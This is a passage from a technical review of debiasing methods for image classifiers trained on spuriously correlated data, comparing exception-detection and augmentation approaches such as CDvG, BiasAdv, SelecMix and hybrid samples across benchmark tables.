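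Neither recipe hurt performance on ordinary CIFAR-10, which has no planted bias. They scored 84.16% and 83.87%, compared with 83.26% for the vanilla model. The main drawback is the computation required, since the diffusion model took about 14 hours to train on BFFHQ's 19,200 images. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may be worse on very small datasets.

### Other signals

Zhao and colleagues train two biased networks side by side, each only on images whose class it predicts with confidence. If just one of them is confident about an image, that network has probably memorised it, so the method reverses the update for that image. An image's final score is one minus the probability of its class, averaged over both networks and all epochs. A second technique, gradient alignment, then trains the debiased network. In each batch it multiplies the loss of the likely aligned images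 by

r = (sum of 1 − p over likely exceptions) / (γ × sum of 1 − p over likely aligned images)

where p is the debiased network's probability for the correct class. With γ = 1, both groups have roughly equal influence throughout training, even after the network has fitted the exceptions.

Echoes, which Hu, Tu and Sang introduced in 2023, uses repeated misclassification to identify bias-conflicting images. It lowers the weight of images that the biased model gets wrong, so they influence that model less and less. The debiased model trains with the inverse of these weights.

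*Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) uses the biased network's features instead of its loss to find exceptions. Aligned images of one class have similar feature vectors because they share a bias attribute, while exceptions lie further out. For each class, a standard outlier detector learns where the correctly classified images lie and marks images outside that region. The method's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70 on Waterbirds, against 0.42 for *Just Train Twice*.

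The signal in Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, is an estimate of how much the loss on an image would rise if it were missing from the training set. Researchers already used this to find wrong labels:

self-influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. An aligned image has many others like it, so removing it should change little. On fully trained networks, precision was mostly below 25%, because the networks had also learned the features that define the class. Precision was much higher after five epochs with generalised cross-entropy. Jung and colleagues then fine-tune an existing model on the highest-scoring images and a sample of the rest. On Waterbirds, this raised the vanilla model's worst-group accuracy from 68.74% to 87.64%.

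On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with no correlation, the vanilla model scored 76.03%, LfF 63.42% and DisEnt 66.59%. Fine-tuning the vanilla model with self-influence gave 73.57%, so this unneeded correction lowered the score far less than LfF or DisEnt did.

### How much accuracy better identification brings

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of the idea behind all these methods. They combined gradient alignment with several ways of scoring exceptions, which had similar precision and differed mainly in recall. The table shows recall and unbiased accuracy as percentages for Colored MNIST at σ = 2% and a version of CelebA at σ = 1%.

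| Source of the scores | Recall, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, Colored MNIST | Recall, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.8 | 49.2 | 1.5 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary network, stopped early | 2.2 | 58.9 | 20.6 | 86.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 23.4 | 76.6 | 16.9 | 84.2 |
| The same, averaged over epochs | 45.7 | 86.3 | 27.3 | 86.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues' full method | 84.8 | 89.5 | 50.0 | 89.1 |

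Better identification helped, but with diminishing returns. On Colored MNIST, raising recall from 23.4% to 45.7% added almost 10 points, and nearly doubling it again added 3. Very poor identification did worse than the vanilla model, which uses none and scored 73.6%. With so few exceptions marked, the network probably memorised those and gave too little weight to everything else.

Pastore and colleagues' results also support the claim. When they replaced their own marks with those from *Just Train Twice* and kept the rest of their method, accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell by 7.2 points on BFFHQ but only 1.5 on Waterbirds. Replacing their marks with true bias labels raised accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points at σ = 5% and by 8.7 points at σ = 0.5%, where their detector was least accurate.

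Zhao and colleagues had much less to gain, because at σ = 0.5% they could already identify about 95% of the exceptions from their scores in both Type 0 and Type 1 of Corrupted CIFAR-10. With true bias labels, accuracy went from 35.0% to 33.9% on Type 0 and from 41.8% to 43.6% on Type 1. Even when every exception is correctly identified, a classifier trained with only about 25 exceptions per class therefore gets more than half of the test images wrong.

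How a method uses the marks can matter more than making them slightly more accurate. On Colored MNIST at σ = 1%, with true bias labels, accuracy at the end of training was 65.5% with fixed weights based on group size and 84.4% with gradient alignment. Learning more from the aligned images also helped. Zhao and colleagues added a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. At σ = 0.5% on Type 0, this raised their method's accuracy at the end of training from 34.3% to 44.5%, a far larger gain than true bias labels gave.

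## Making exceptions by translation, adversarial change and mixing (2022 to 2024)

Even when a method identifies every exception, the network has very few to learn from, so several groups went back to making new ones. DisEnt had swapped feature vectors that people could not inspect, and BiaSwap needed real exceptions as a source of unusual bias attributes. The five methods in this section all produce images. Two translate an image with a generator, one adds a small adversarial change, and two blend pairs of images. They all still rely on a network that has learned the shortcut, so they all assume that the bias attribute is the easier one to learn.

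### CDvG: borrowing the bias of another class

If every 0 in the training set is red and every 1 is green, the set has no green 0s, but it still contains green. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in CDvG, a method meant to work without any bias-conflicting images. CDvG gives a 0 the usual colour of another class, such as green.

It does so with StarGAN, an existing image translator. StarGAN's generator takes an image and a target class. Training penalises it if the output looks fake, if a classifier doesn't assign the output to the target class, or if the original image can't be recovered. Normally the aim would be to turn a 0 into a 1. But on biased data the classifier recognises 1s by their green colour, so the generator can get a 0 classified as a 1 by painting it green, and leaving the shape alone makes the original easier to recover.

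Training the final classifier then takes three steps:

1. Pick a random target class for each image and translate the image to it.
2. Randomly crop and flip both versions (without flips for digits). Jung and colleagues left out random colour changes because most of the biases involve colour.
3. Minimise cross-entropy on both versions, using the original class as the label, plus a contrastive loss.

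For an image i and its other version j, the contrastive loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(i, j) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, k) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, τ is 0.01, and the sum runs over every image k in the batch except i. The loss is low when the features of a red 0 and its green version are more similar to each other than to those of any other image in the batch. Colour can't help the network match the two images, so the network has to use what they share.

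The table gives accuracy in per cent, on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ and on unbiased test sets for the others.

| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt | CDvG | CDvG with LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0 | 12.53 | 13.16 | 11.65 | 96.16 | 96.48 |
| | 0.5% | 39.12 | 66.54 | 62.13 | 95.73 | 96.20 |
| | 5% | 83.93 | 83.30 | 85.00 | 96.73 | 96.98 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0 | 16.05 | 15.88 | 18.76 | 28.44 | 29.24 |
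| | 0.5% | 20.87 | 25.58 | 28.62 | 31.50 | 39.07 |
| | 5% | 41.12 | 48.49 | 46.41 | 42.75 | 52.31 |
| BFFHQ | 0 | 37.93 | 39.67 | 38.13 | 48.80 | 49.60 |
| | 0.5% | 52.40 | 58.07 | 54.33 | 56.80 | 62.20 |

On Colored MNIST the claim holds. CDvG's accuracy barely depends on σ and is about what Nam and colleagues' network reached on data without the correlation. The results on the other two datasets are much less convincing. At σ = 0, CDvG misclassified more than 70% of the Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and its 48.80% accuracy on BFFHQ is slightly worse than guessing between young and old. It weakened the gender shortcut but did not produce a usable age classifier. Accuracy after the last epoch, reported in an appendix table, was 31.24% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and only 42.80% on BFFHQ.

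A fully biased dataset is also the extreme case of Lin and colleagues' theorem, since shape and colour both predict the class perfectly. CDvG succeeded on the digits because StarGAN's classifier learned colour, which happened to be the bias attribute.

CDvG makes no special use of real exceptions when they exist, which is probably why LfF beat it on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 5%. Combining CDvG with LfF gave the best result in every row. CDvG needs one extra generator, about the size of the classifier. Using a newer version of StarGAN, six times as large, raised CDvG's accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 5% from 42.75% to 47.80%.

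### A2: adapting a generator to a handful of exceptions

In *A2*, An, Kim and colleagues use only a few of the real exceptions. To find them, they train a biased classifier with generalised cross-entropy and keep the 10 training images with the highest loss. They also train a generator, StyleGAN2, on the whole biased dataset to turn random vectors into images. They then continue training a copy of the generator on only the 10 selected images.

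A generator trained on so few images tends to reproduce them. To prevent this, A2 feeds the same random vectors to both generators and penalises the adapted copy if the similarities among its images differ from those among the original's. Two vectors that produced similar digits before adaptation should still produce similar digits after it, though in new colours. A2 then finds, for each bias-aligned training image, a vector from which the original generator reproduces it, and passes that vector to the adapted copy. It adds the translated image to the training set with the same class label.

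On bias-conflicting images at σ = 0.5%, A2 scored 67.47% on Colored MNIST, against 60.96% for DisEnt and 33.36% for the vanilla model. Its gains were small on BFFHQ (56.73%, against 55.73% for LfF) and Corrupted CIFAR-10 (15.96%, against 13.23% for the vanilla model). With a single exception per class, A2 led on all three datasets, but its 47.87% on BFFHQ was again below chance. A2 lost its advantage when exceptions were more common. At σ = 5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 28.23%, against 35.20% for LfF.

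### BiasAdv: attacking the biased model

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image that causes a network to misclassify it. Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *BiasAdv*, attack the biased network while protecting the answer of the debiased one. For an image x of class y, they look for the change ε, within a size limit, that maximises

L_B(x + ε, y) − λ × L_D(x + ε, y)

L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks. λ sets the strength of the protection and is 1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the other datasets. The search takes three to seven small steps in the direction that increases this quantity.

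Suppose the image is a red 0, λ is 1, and the two networks respond to four possible changes as follows.

| Change | Biased network's probability of 0 | Debiased network's probability of 0 | L_B − L_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| Colour moves towards green | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| Outline breaks up | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| Faint pattern, digit still looks red | 0.01 | 0.88 | 4.5 |

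The second term works as intended, since the colour change scores much higher than the damaged outline. But the formula doesn't refer to colour. If a faint pattern disrupts the biased network's predictions even more than the colour change does, the attack will produce that pattern instead, and the digit will stay red.

The debiased network trains on both versions of each image. When Lim and colleagues combine the method with LfF, the original keeps its LfF weight W and the altered version gets β × (1 − W), where β is a constant. With β = 1.5, a red 0 with a weight of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.2 in its altered version. The aligned images that LfF gives little weight therefore count much more in their altered versions, where the shortcut has supposedly been removed. The method doesn't require training an image generator, but each attack step requires extra computation through both networks.

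The next table shows unbiased accuracy for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ and BAR, in per cent. Lim and colleagues took the DisEnt figures from earlier papers.

| Dataset | σ | DisEnt | Vanilla | Vanilla with BiasAdv | LfF | LfF with BiasAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 29.95 | 21.29 | 28.43 | 28.81 | 36.78 |
| | 2% | 41.78 | 29.66 | 36.80 | 40.66 | 48.36 |
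| | 5% | 51.13 | 37.05 | 48.00 | 50.72 | 57.78 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 63.87 | 54.07 | 57.73 | 62.97 | 72.40 |
| BAR | 1% | 52.30 | 57.65 | 60.78 | 57.71 | 63.20 |
| | 5% | 63.50 | 68.60 | 72.25 | 67.48 | 72.62 |

Lim and colleagues report improvements of up to 22.8% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 13.4% on BFFHQ over the best earlier method, DisEnt, both at σ = 0.5%. These are relative gains, but the absolute gains of 6.8 and 8.5 percentage points are still clear. The benefit nearly disappeared on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the bias attribute is an indoor or outdoor setting. At σ = 1%, BiasAdv raised LfF's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 52.78% to 53.47%, well within the variation between runs.

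BiasAdv also reduced the accuracy that LfF loses on aligned images. On BFFHQ, the published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 87% to 92% on aligned images and by more than nine points on conflicting images.

### SelecMix and learnable mixing

Mixup, a common training technique, blends random pairs of images along with their labels. In SelecMix, Hwang and colleagues choose the pairs. For each image i in a batch, the method picks a partner k by one of two rules, switching between them at random from batch to batch:

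- Same class, different bias: k is the image of the same class with the lowest similarity z_i · z_k.
- Different class, similar bias: k is the image of another class with the highest similarity z_i · z_k.

The vectors z come from a biased network whose contrastive loss gives extra weight to pairs it already finds similar, much as generalised cross-entropy does for single images. This groups images by bias attribute. The new image is

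λ × x_i + (1 − λ) × x_k, with label y_k

where λ is random but never above 0.5. The partner thus supplies at least half of the blend, and three quarters on average.

With λ = 0.3, the first rule could pair a red 0 with a green 0, and the blend would be a mostly green 0. Arora and Mazumder's hybrid samples, designed for small training sets, also blend within a class. The second rule could pair the red 0 with a red 7. The blend would be all red, show a 7 with a faint 0 behind it, and be labelled 7.

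Both rules search only the current batch, which often contains no suitable image. A batch of 256 digits has about 26 zeros. At σ = 1%, roughly three batches in four therefore contain no 0 of an unusual colour, and the method blends the red 0 with another red 0.

At σ = 0.5%, SelecMix nevertheless raised the vanilla model's accuracy from 35.71% to 70.47% on Colored MNIST, from 23.26% to 38.14% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and from 56.20% to 71.60% on the conflicting images of BFFHQ. DisEnt reached 67.37%, 30.04% and 61.60% in the same tests. All these figures are somewhat high because Hwang and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy. On UTKFace, another face dataset, three of four tasks improved by less than one point and the fourth by about three. Hwang and colleagues also warn that the method could increase a model's reliance on the bias when the bias is not the easier attribute to learn,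 and that nobody knows how to check this in advance.

Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, first split the training set into likely aligned and likely conflicting images, based on how often a network classified each one correctly during training. They then blend one image from each part, along with their labels. A small network sets the distribution of the blending proportion λ and is trained to make the blends as hard as possible for the classifier.

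Their accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5% was 43.9%, compared with 38.14% for SelecMix. However, their classifier had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, whereas Hwang and colleagues' network, which produced the SelecMix figure, had not. Learning the proportions contributed little, since fixed random proportions scored within about a point of the learned ones on every dataset.

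### A new bias attribute, or only a fooled network?

A method can score higher without making real exceptions, because extra images can help in other ways. The most direct check is to show the new images to a separate classifier that has learned the bias attribute from unbiased data. Of these teams, only Jung and colleagues did this. On Colored MNIST, their colour classifier soon classified the translated digits as the target colour, while a digit classifier became less and less likely to classify them as the target digit, so CDvG does make real exceptions such as green 0s. On BFFHQ the difference between the two classifiers was smaller, so the translation separated gender from age less cleanly. The faces gained pink lips, eye make-up or beards, but did not look like real photographs.

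The ablation on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 0 is consistent with this. Using translated images without the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 16.04% to 24.25%, and adding the loss raised it to 28.44%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the translated images. Contrastive training on images that were only cropped and flipped gave 18.29%.

A2's images also change visibly. A red 0 turned bluish, mixing colours from several exceptions. But the result can only be as good as the selected exceptions, and on BFFHQ only 60% of those were bias-conflicting. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, An and colleagues found that some translations combined so many corruptions that the object was hard to recognise. Yet 97% of the translated images in that dataset got a good automatic quality score, so the score can't show whether an image has kept its class.

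BiasAdv is the method most open to the objection that it merely fools a network. In the published example, the biased network switches from 99% "old" to 99% "young", yet a person can hardly see any change in the face. Lim and colleagues answer that the altered images count as exceptions for the network. They plotted the debiased network's features for faces of one class, and the altered images fell among the real bias-conflicting ones. The plot shows how that network represents the images, but it doesn't show that their gender has changed.

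Their ablation is better evidence that the attack has a specific effect. The table gives percentage accuracy on BFFHQ's bias-conflicting images when each kind of altered image is added to LfF's training data.

| Added images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.97 |
| Random noise | 64.27 |
| Attack on the debiased network | 60.80 |
| Attack on the biased network, no protection (λ = 0) | 66.13 |
| Full BiasAdv | 72.40 |

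The choice of target affected how much the first three kinds of image helped, which suggests that not just any disturbance would work. Preserving the debiased network's prediction added another six points. The most likely explanation is that the attack removes or reverses some of the cues the biased network uses, including cues people don't notice. The resulting image can therefore be useful for training even if it doesn't look like an old woman.

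A blended image has an unusual bias attribute by construction if its partner really is an exception. Hwang and colleagues tested how well SelecMix chooses partners by giving it the true bias labels. At σ = 1%, the labels barely changed accuracy on Colored MNIST (83.38% with labels, 83.55% without) or Corrupted CIFAR-10 (41.66% and 41.87%). On BFFHQ, they raised it from 71.60% to 75.00%. A simple classifier trained on the biased network's features predicted gender correctly on BFFHQ only 59% of the time, so many of the chosen pairs were probably not the intended ones. Choosing pairs still matters, since ordinary mixup lowered the vanilla model's accuracy on BFFHQ from 56.20% to 52.80%.

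It remains unclear whether blending the images helps, or only choosing which ones to blend. Repeatedly choosing exceptions as partners also shows them to the network more often. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, separated the two effects by putting the chosen images into the batch without blending them. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did no better than plain resampling, so all of its advantage came from showing rare combinations more often. On a set of yearbook portraits, blending images within a class did help in its own right.

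Teney and colleagues used known bias labels and did not test SelecMix, which Teney helped develop. Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with LISA, a method of the kind Teney and colleagues studied, using true bias labels for both. On Colored MNIST at σ = 1%, SelecMix scored 83.38% and LISA 74.42%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gap to SelecMix's blends staying close to the exceptions. But SelecMix also gives the exception three quarters of each blend on average, while LISA gives it half, so the greater emphasis on rare images could explain the gap equally well.

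Results from Morerio and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the conflicting images of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5%, accuracy was 42.5% when likely exceptions were blended with each other and 42.7% when they were blended with likely aligned images. Over the whole test set, the second method was 2.7 points more accurate, so using aligned images mainly improved accuracy on other aligned images.

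Fully biased data (σ = 0) are a harder test because they contain no real exceptions to emphasise. *BiasEdit* tested SelecMix and BiasAdv on such data, selecting checkpoints by accuracy on held-out training data. On the conflicting images of Colored MNIST, SelecMix scored 2.22%, BiasAdv 2.88% and the vanilla model 0.56%. On BFFHQ, SelecMix scored 39.20% and BiasAdv 40.66%, little better than the vanilla model's 37.96%. SelecMix has no suitable images to mix in such data. BiasAdv does not need exceptions in principle, but here its debiased network has also learned the shortcut, so the term that preserves that network's prediction also preserves the colour.

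When the team instead chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on conflicting test images, SelecMix scored 83.71% on Waterbirds, but the same checkpoint scored only 27.94% on the aligned images. It was still using the background, but in reverse.

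## What happens when the training set is small (2023 to 2026)

A training set can have too few exceptions just because it is small. Most of the experiments described so far used between 19,000 and 60,000 images, so even at σ = 1% the training sets contained about 200 exceptions or more. Arora and Mazumder note that real datasets are often much smaller, because labelling is expensive or because people's images stay on their own devices for privacy. In 2023 they cut four standard benchmarks to a tenth or a twentieth of their size. On three of the four, LfF, DisEnt and DebiAN then did little or no better than the vanilla model. Arora and Mazumder proposed hybrid samples as a remedy. These blend likely exceptions with ordinary images of the same class.

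### The reduced benchmarks

The small training sets were random samples from each class, with 5% of Colored MNIST (3,000 images) and 10% of Corrupted CIFAR-10 Type 0 (5,000), Corrupted CIFAR-10 Type 1 (5,000) and BFFHQ (2,000). The share of exceptions, σ, stayed about the same, so their number shrank with the dataset. At σ = 1%, the 3,000 Colored MNIST images include about 30 exceptions, or three per digit class. The test sets stayed at full size. The classifier was a small fully connected network for Colored MNIST and a ResNet-18 without pretrained weights for the other datasets.

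The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ and on unbiased test sets for the other datasets. Most figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. Two rows come from an extra experiment with even smaller samples of Colored MNIST.

| Dataset | Images | σ | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt | DebiAN | Hybrid samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3,000 | 1% | 39.47 | 43.66 | 42.34 | 35.86 | 48.92 |
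| | 3,000 | 2% | 43.66 | 56.58 | 54.53 | 41.72 | 61.82 |
| | 3,000 | 5% | 58.74 | 68.83 | 67.42 | 58.17 | 74.61 |
| | 1,200 | 5% | 57.04 | 65.58 | 63.18 | 56.54 | 69.08 |
| | 600 | 5% | 47.51 | 52.33 | 51.02 | 47.43 | 55.72 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Type 0 | 5,000 | 1% | 25.00 | 25.44 | 27.42 | 24.66 | 30.66 |
| | 5,000 | 2% | 25.68 | 27.53 | 27.34 | 26.00 | 31.73 |
| | 5,000 | 5% | 29.40 | 30.71 | 32.23 | 29.01 | 36.30 |
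| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Type 1 | 5,000 | 1% | 25.03 | 25.33 | 24.68 | 25.48 | 31.69 |
| | 5,000 | 2% | 26.73 | 27.90 | 27.93 | 27.04 | 34.42 |
| | 5,000 | 5% | 30.84 | 32.15 | 33.16 | 31.56 | 41.23 |
| BFFHQ | 2,000 | 5% | 59.86 | 59.20 | 59.13 | 58.40 | 63.86 |

The contrast with full-size data is sharpest on Type 1. With all 50,000 images and σ = 5%, Arora and Mazumder report 41.27% for the vanilla model, 58.77% for LfF and 59.3% for DisEnt. With 5,000 images, LfF's lead over the vanilla model fell from 17.5 points to 1.3. The full-data figures appear to come from earlier papers, since the vanilla score exactly matches Nam and colleagues' result with ResNet-20, and the other two exactly match ResNet-18 results in the DisEnt paper by Lee and colleagues. The size of LfF's lead on the full data is therefore uncertain, but LfF's own score dropped by more than 25 points, which differences between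 laboratories are unlikely to explain.

On Colored MNIST, by contrast, LfF trained on 3,000 images still beat the vanilla model by 4 points at σ = 1%, 13 at 2% and 10 at 5%. In Nam and colleagues' experiments with 60,000 images, the gains were 24, 18 and 8 points. LfF lost most of its benefit only at σ = 1%, where the smaller training set had about 30 bias-conflicting images.

On BFFHQ, all three earlier methods scored slightly below the vanilla model. LfF and DisEnt were about 0.7 points behind, which is three or four of the 500 bias-conflicting test faces, and LfF's margin of error was 3 points. This is good evidence that the methods did not help, but only weak evidence that they did harm. The size of the dataset may not be the cause, since LfF and DisEnt also fell below the vanilla model on full-size BFFHQ at σ = 5% in Lee and colleagues' BiasEnsemble paper. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing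 of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy than no debiasing on UrbanCars, a set of car images. That experiment used features from CLIP, a large network pretrained on captioned images, and did not test small datasets.

DebiAN never beat the vanilla model by more than 0.72 points. Arora and Mazumder suggest that it cannot identify the bias from so few exceptions. Its mild weighting may also contribute, since 30 exceptions would have little influence among 3,000 images even if DebiAN found them all.

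### How hybrid samples work

Arora and Mazumder keep LfF's biased and debiased networks and its weight W, but add blended images to the debiased network's training data. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Train the biased network on the real images with generalised cross-entropy.
2. Compute W for each image from the losses of the two networks, and rank the images by W.
3. Mark the images with the highest W as likely exceptions and the rest as likely bias-aligned. A setting called the filtering ratio, t, determines how many: the marked share is 1 − t.
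4. Blend likely exceptions, pixel by pixel, with likely aligned images of the same class.
5. Pass each blend through both networks to compute its own weight.
6. Train the debiased network on the real images and the blends.

The blend is

x_h = α × x_bc + (1 − α) × x_ba

where x_bc is the likely exception and x_ba the likely aligned image. Both have the same class, so the blend keeps that label. The debiased network's loss is

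L = Σ W(x) × CE(x) + β × Σ W(x_h) × CE(x_h)

where the first sum covers the real images and the second covers the blends. The settings differ between datasets:

| Dataset | t | Share marked as exceptions | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.95 | 5% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BFFHQ | 0.9 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the method blends a green 0 with a red 0 at α = 0.5, so that both digits appear at half strength. If the biased network still recognises the red, its loss might be 0.2. With a loss of 0.6 in the debiased network, the blend's weight would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the green instead raises the biased network's loss to 2.0, the weight rises to 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.6) = 0.77. The second weighting thus reduces the influence of blends in which the shortcut still works.

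Blending is meant to show the network more exceptions without letting it memorise the few real ones. Each exception can be blended with many aligned images, each of which contributes some of its shape. On Colored MNIST, however, α = 0.9 leaves only a tenth of the aligned image. The blend is nearly a copy of the green 0 with a faint red digit over it, so it adds little variety in handwriting, and the method is close to showing the exceptions more often with some added noise.

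Hybrid samples gave the best result in every row of the main table, beating the next best method by 3 to 8 points. On the full Type 1 dataset at σ = 5%, they reached 62.3% accuracy, 3 points above DisEnt. With a tenth of the data, the method's accuracy fell by 21 points, while that of DisEnt and LfF fell by 26 or 27. Even in its best result on the small CIFAR-10 sets, however, the debiased network misclassified almost 59% of the test images. On Colored MNIST at σ = 5%, its lead over LfF also shrank with less data, from 5.8 points with 3,000 images to about 3.5 with 1,200 or 600.

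Arora and Mazumder compared their hybrid samples with two standard techniques on the set of 3,000 digits at σ = 5%. Hybrid samples scored 74.61%, compared with 53.38% for Mixup and 58.88% for CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Both standard techniques also did worse than LfF, which uses no blending and scored 68.83%. The test shows that indiscriminate mixing is a poor substitute, but Mixup and CutMix change the labels as well as the images. The test also omits the simplest alternative, repeating the marked images without blending them.

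### Other explanations for the gain

The method marks a fixed share of each batch, however many exceptions the batch contains. On average, the share of marked images that are true exceptions cannot exceed

σ / (1 − t)

On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at σ = 1%, this limit is 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%. Even with a perfect ranking, nine in ten marked images are bias-aligned, and blending them with other aligned images produces no bias-conflicting images. The limit rises to 20% at σ = 2% and 50% at σ = 5%. For Colored MNIST, where the method marks half as large a share of the images, the limits are 20%, 40% and 100%.

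Arora and Mazumder plot the false positive rate of their selection on Colored MNIST and describe it as extremely low. By the usual definition, this is the share of aligned images that the method wrongly marks. When the method marks only 5% of all images, at σ = 5%, the rate would be 5.3% even if every marked image were aligned. They don't report precision, which would be more informative.

Another of their experiments suggests that accurate selection matters less than one might expect. On Type 1 at σ = 5%, they marked every image whose W was above a fixed threshold, instead of a fixed share of the batch. Accuracy dropped by 0.92 points with a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.37 with 0.1. The 0.1 threshold marks at least as many images as 0.5, so it presumably lets in more aligned ones, yet most of the gain over LfF remained. A threshold of 0.9, which marks the fewest images, lowered accuracy by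 9.04 points.

Pretraining may also contribute. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, Arora and Mazumder first trained their model to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no class labels. They mention this step only for their own method. If LfF, DisEnt and DebiAN started from random parameters, the comparison gives hybrid samples an advantage unrelated to blending. That advantage could be large. When Zhao and colleagues added rotation prediction to their method on full-size Type 0, accuracy rose by 10 points, although they trained on both tasks together rather than one after the other.

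The threshold experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. A drop of 9.04 points from 41.23% leaves 32.19%, almost exactly LfF's 32.15%. If few images passed the threshold of 0.9, this run was close to LfF with rotation pretraining, and the pretraining added almost nothing. But Arora and Mazumder don't report how many images passed, or confirm that this run included the pretraining. Training LfF from the same pretrained network would show how much the pretraining adds.

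The Colored MNIST results avoid this problem because the method used no rotation pretraining there. Hybrid samples beat LfF by 5.3, 5.2 and 5.8 points at the three ratios. With only three runs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap at σ = 1% and 2%, but hybrid samples did better at every ratio and sample size. The best-supported estimate of the improvement from the blends themselves is therefore about 5 points.

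It is also unclear which images Arora and Mazumder used to choose t, α and β. They say they took the best values from "ablation experiments", but they name no validation set for Colored MNIST or Corrupted CIFAR-10. If they compared settings on the test images, the scores for hybrid samples are too high. They had a separate validation set for BFFHQ. In their favour, they kept the same settings at every σ, whereas DisEnt's settings for Corrupted CIFAR-10 varied with σ.

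DisEnt may have been at a particular disadvantage. Lee and colleagues begin swapping features after 10,000 updates, which they chose for full-size datasets. With 256 images per batch, 10,000 updates are about 850 passes through a set of 3,000 digits, long enough for a network to memorise them. If training ended before 10,000 updates, the swapping would never start. Arora and Mazumder don't state how long they trained or whether they changed the starting point, so their results may understate what DisEnt can do with small datasets.

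### Too few exceptions, or too small a share?

Shrinking a dataset at a constant σ removes both exceptions and aligned images. To find out which removal matters, one has to compare datasets with the same number of exceptions but different numbers of aligned images. Arora and Mazumder do not make this comparison, but their Colored MNIST results allow it. The counts in the table are approximate because the samples were random.

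| Exceptions | Images | σ | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt | Hybrid samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 5% | 47.51 | 52.33 | 51.02 | 55.72 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 39.47 | 43.66 | 42.34 | 48.92 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 5% | 57.04 | 65.58 | 63.18 | 69.08 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 2% | 43.66 | 56.58 | 54.53 | 61.82 |

With the same number of exceptions, every method was 7 to 13 points more accurate on the smaller dataset. The extra aligned images in the larger dataset gave the networks more handwriting to learn from, but they also made the shortcut more reliable, and the second effect was stronger. Accuracy fell least with hybrid samples. The number of exceptions also matters, since going from 30 to 60 at a constant σ of 5% raised LfF's accuracy by 13 points.

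The contrast is even greater across papers. Nam and colleagues' vanilla model scored 35.34% with 300 exceptions among 60,000 digits, whereas Arora and Mazumder's scored 58.74% with 150 exceptions among 3,000. The corresponding scores for LfF were 63.39% and 68.83%.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ give different results. The next table compares Arora and Mazumder's results at σ = 5% with results from full-size training sets at σ = 0.5%, which contain about the same number of exceptions.

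| Dataset | Exceptions | Images | Source | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 250 | 5,000 | Arora and Mazumder | 29.40 | 30.71 | 32.23 |
| | 250 | 50,000 | Nam and colleagues | 17.93 | 31.66 | not tested |
| | about 250 | about 50,000 | Lee and colleagues, DisEnt paper | not given | 33.95 | 36.89 |
| Type 1 | 250 | 5,000 | Arora and Mazumder | 30.84 | 32.15 | 33.16 |
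| | 250 | 50,000 | Nam and colleagues | 17.37 | 34.11 | not tested |
| | about 250 | about 50,000 | Lee and colleagues, DisEnt paper | not given | 35.07 | 36.52 |
| BFFHQ | 100 | 2,000 | Arora and Mazumder | 59.86 | 59.20 | 59.13 |
| | 96 | 19,200 | Lee and colleagues, DisEnt paper | 56.87 | 62.20 | 63.87 |
| | 96 | 19,200 | Lee and colleagues, BiasEnsemble paper | 55.64 | 65.19 | 62.08 |

Here the extra aligned images hurt the vanilla model but helped LfF and DisEnt by 1 to 6 points. A likely reason for the gains is that objects and faces vary much more than digits, so a network that can partly ignore the shortcut has more to learn from ordinary images of each class. The comparison is only approximate because Nam and colleagues used ResNet-20 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, whereas the others used ResNet-18, and because the BiasEnsemble figures are each run's best test accuracy. The vanilla model's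 13-point difference on Type 1 could partly reflect the change of network. The comparison of LfF and DisEnt with the DisEnt paper does not involve that change.

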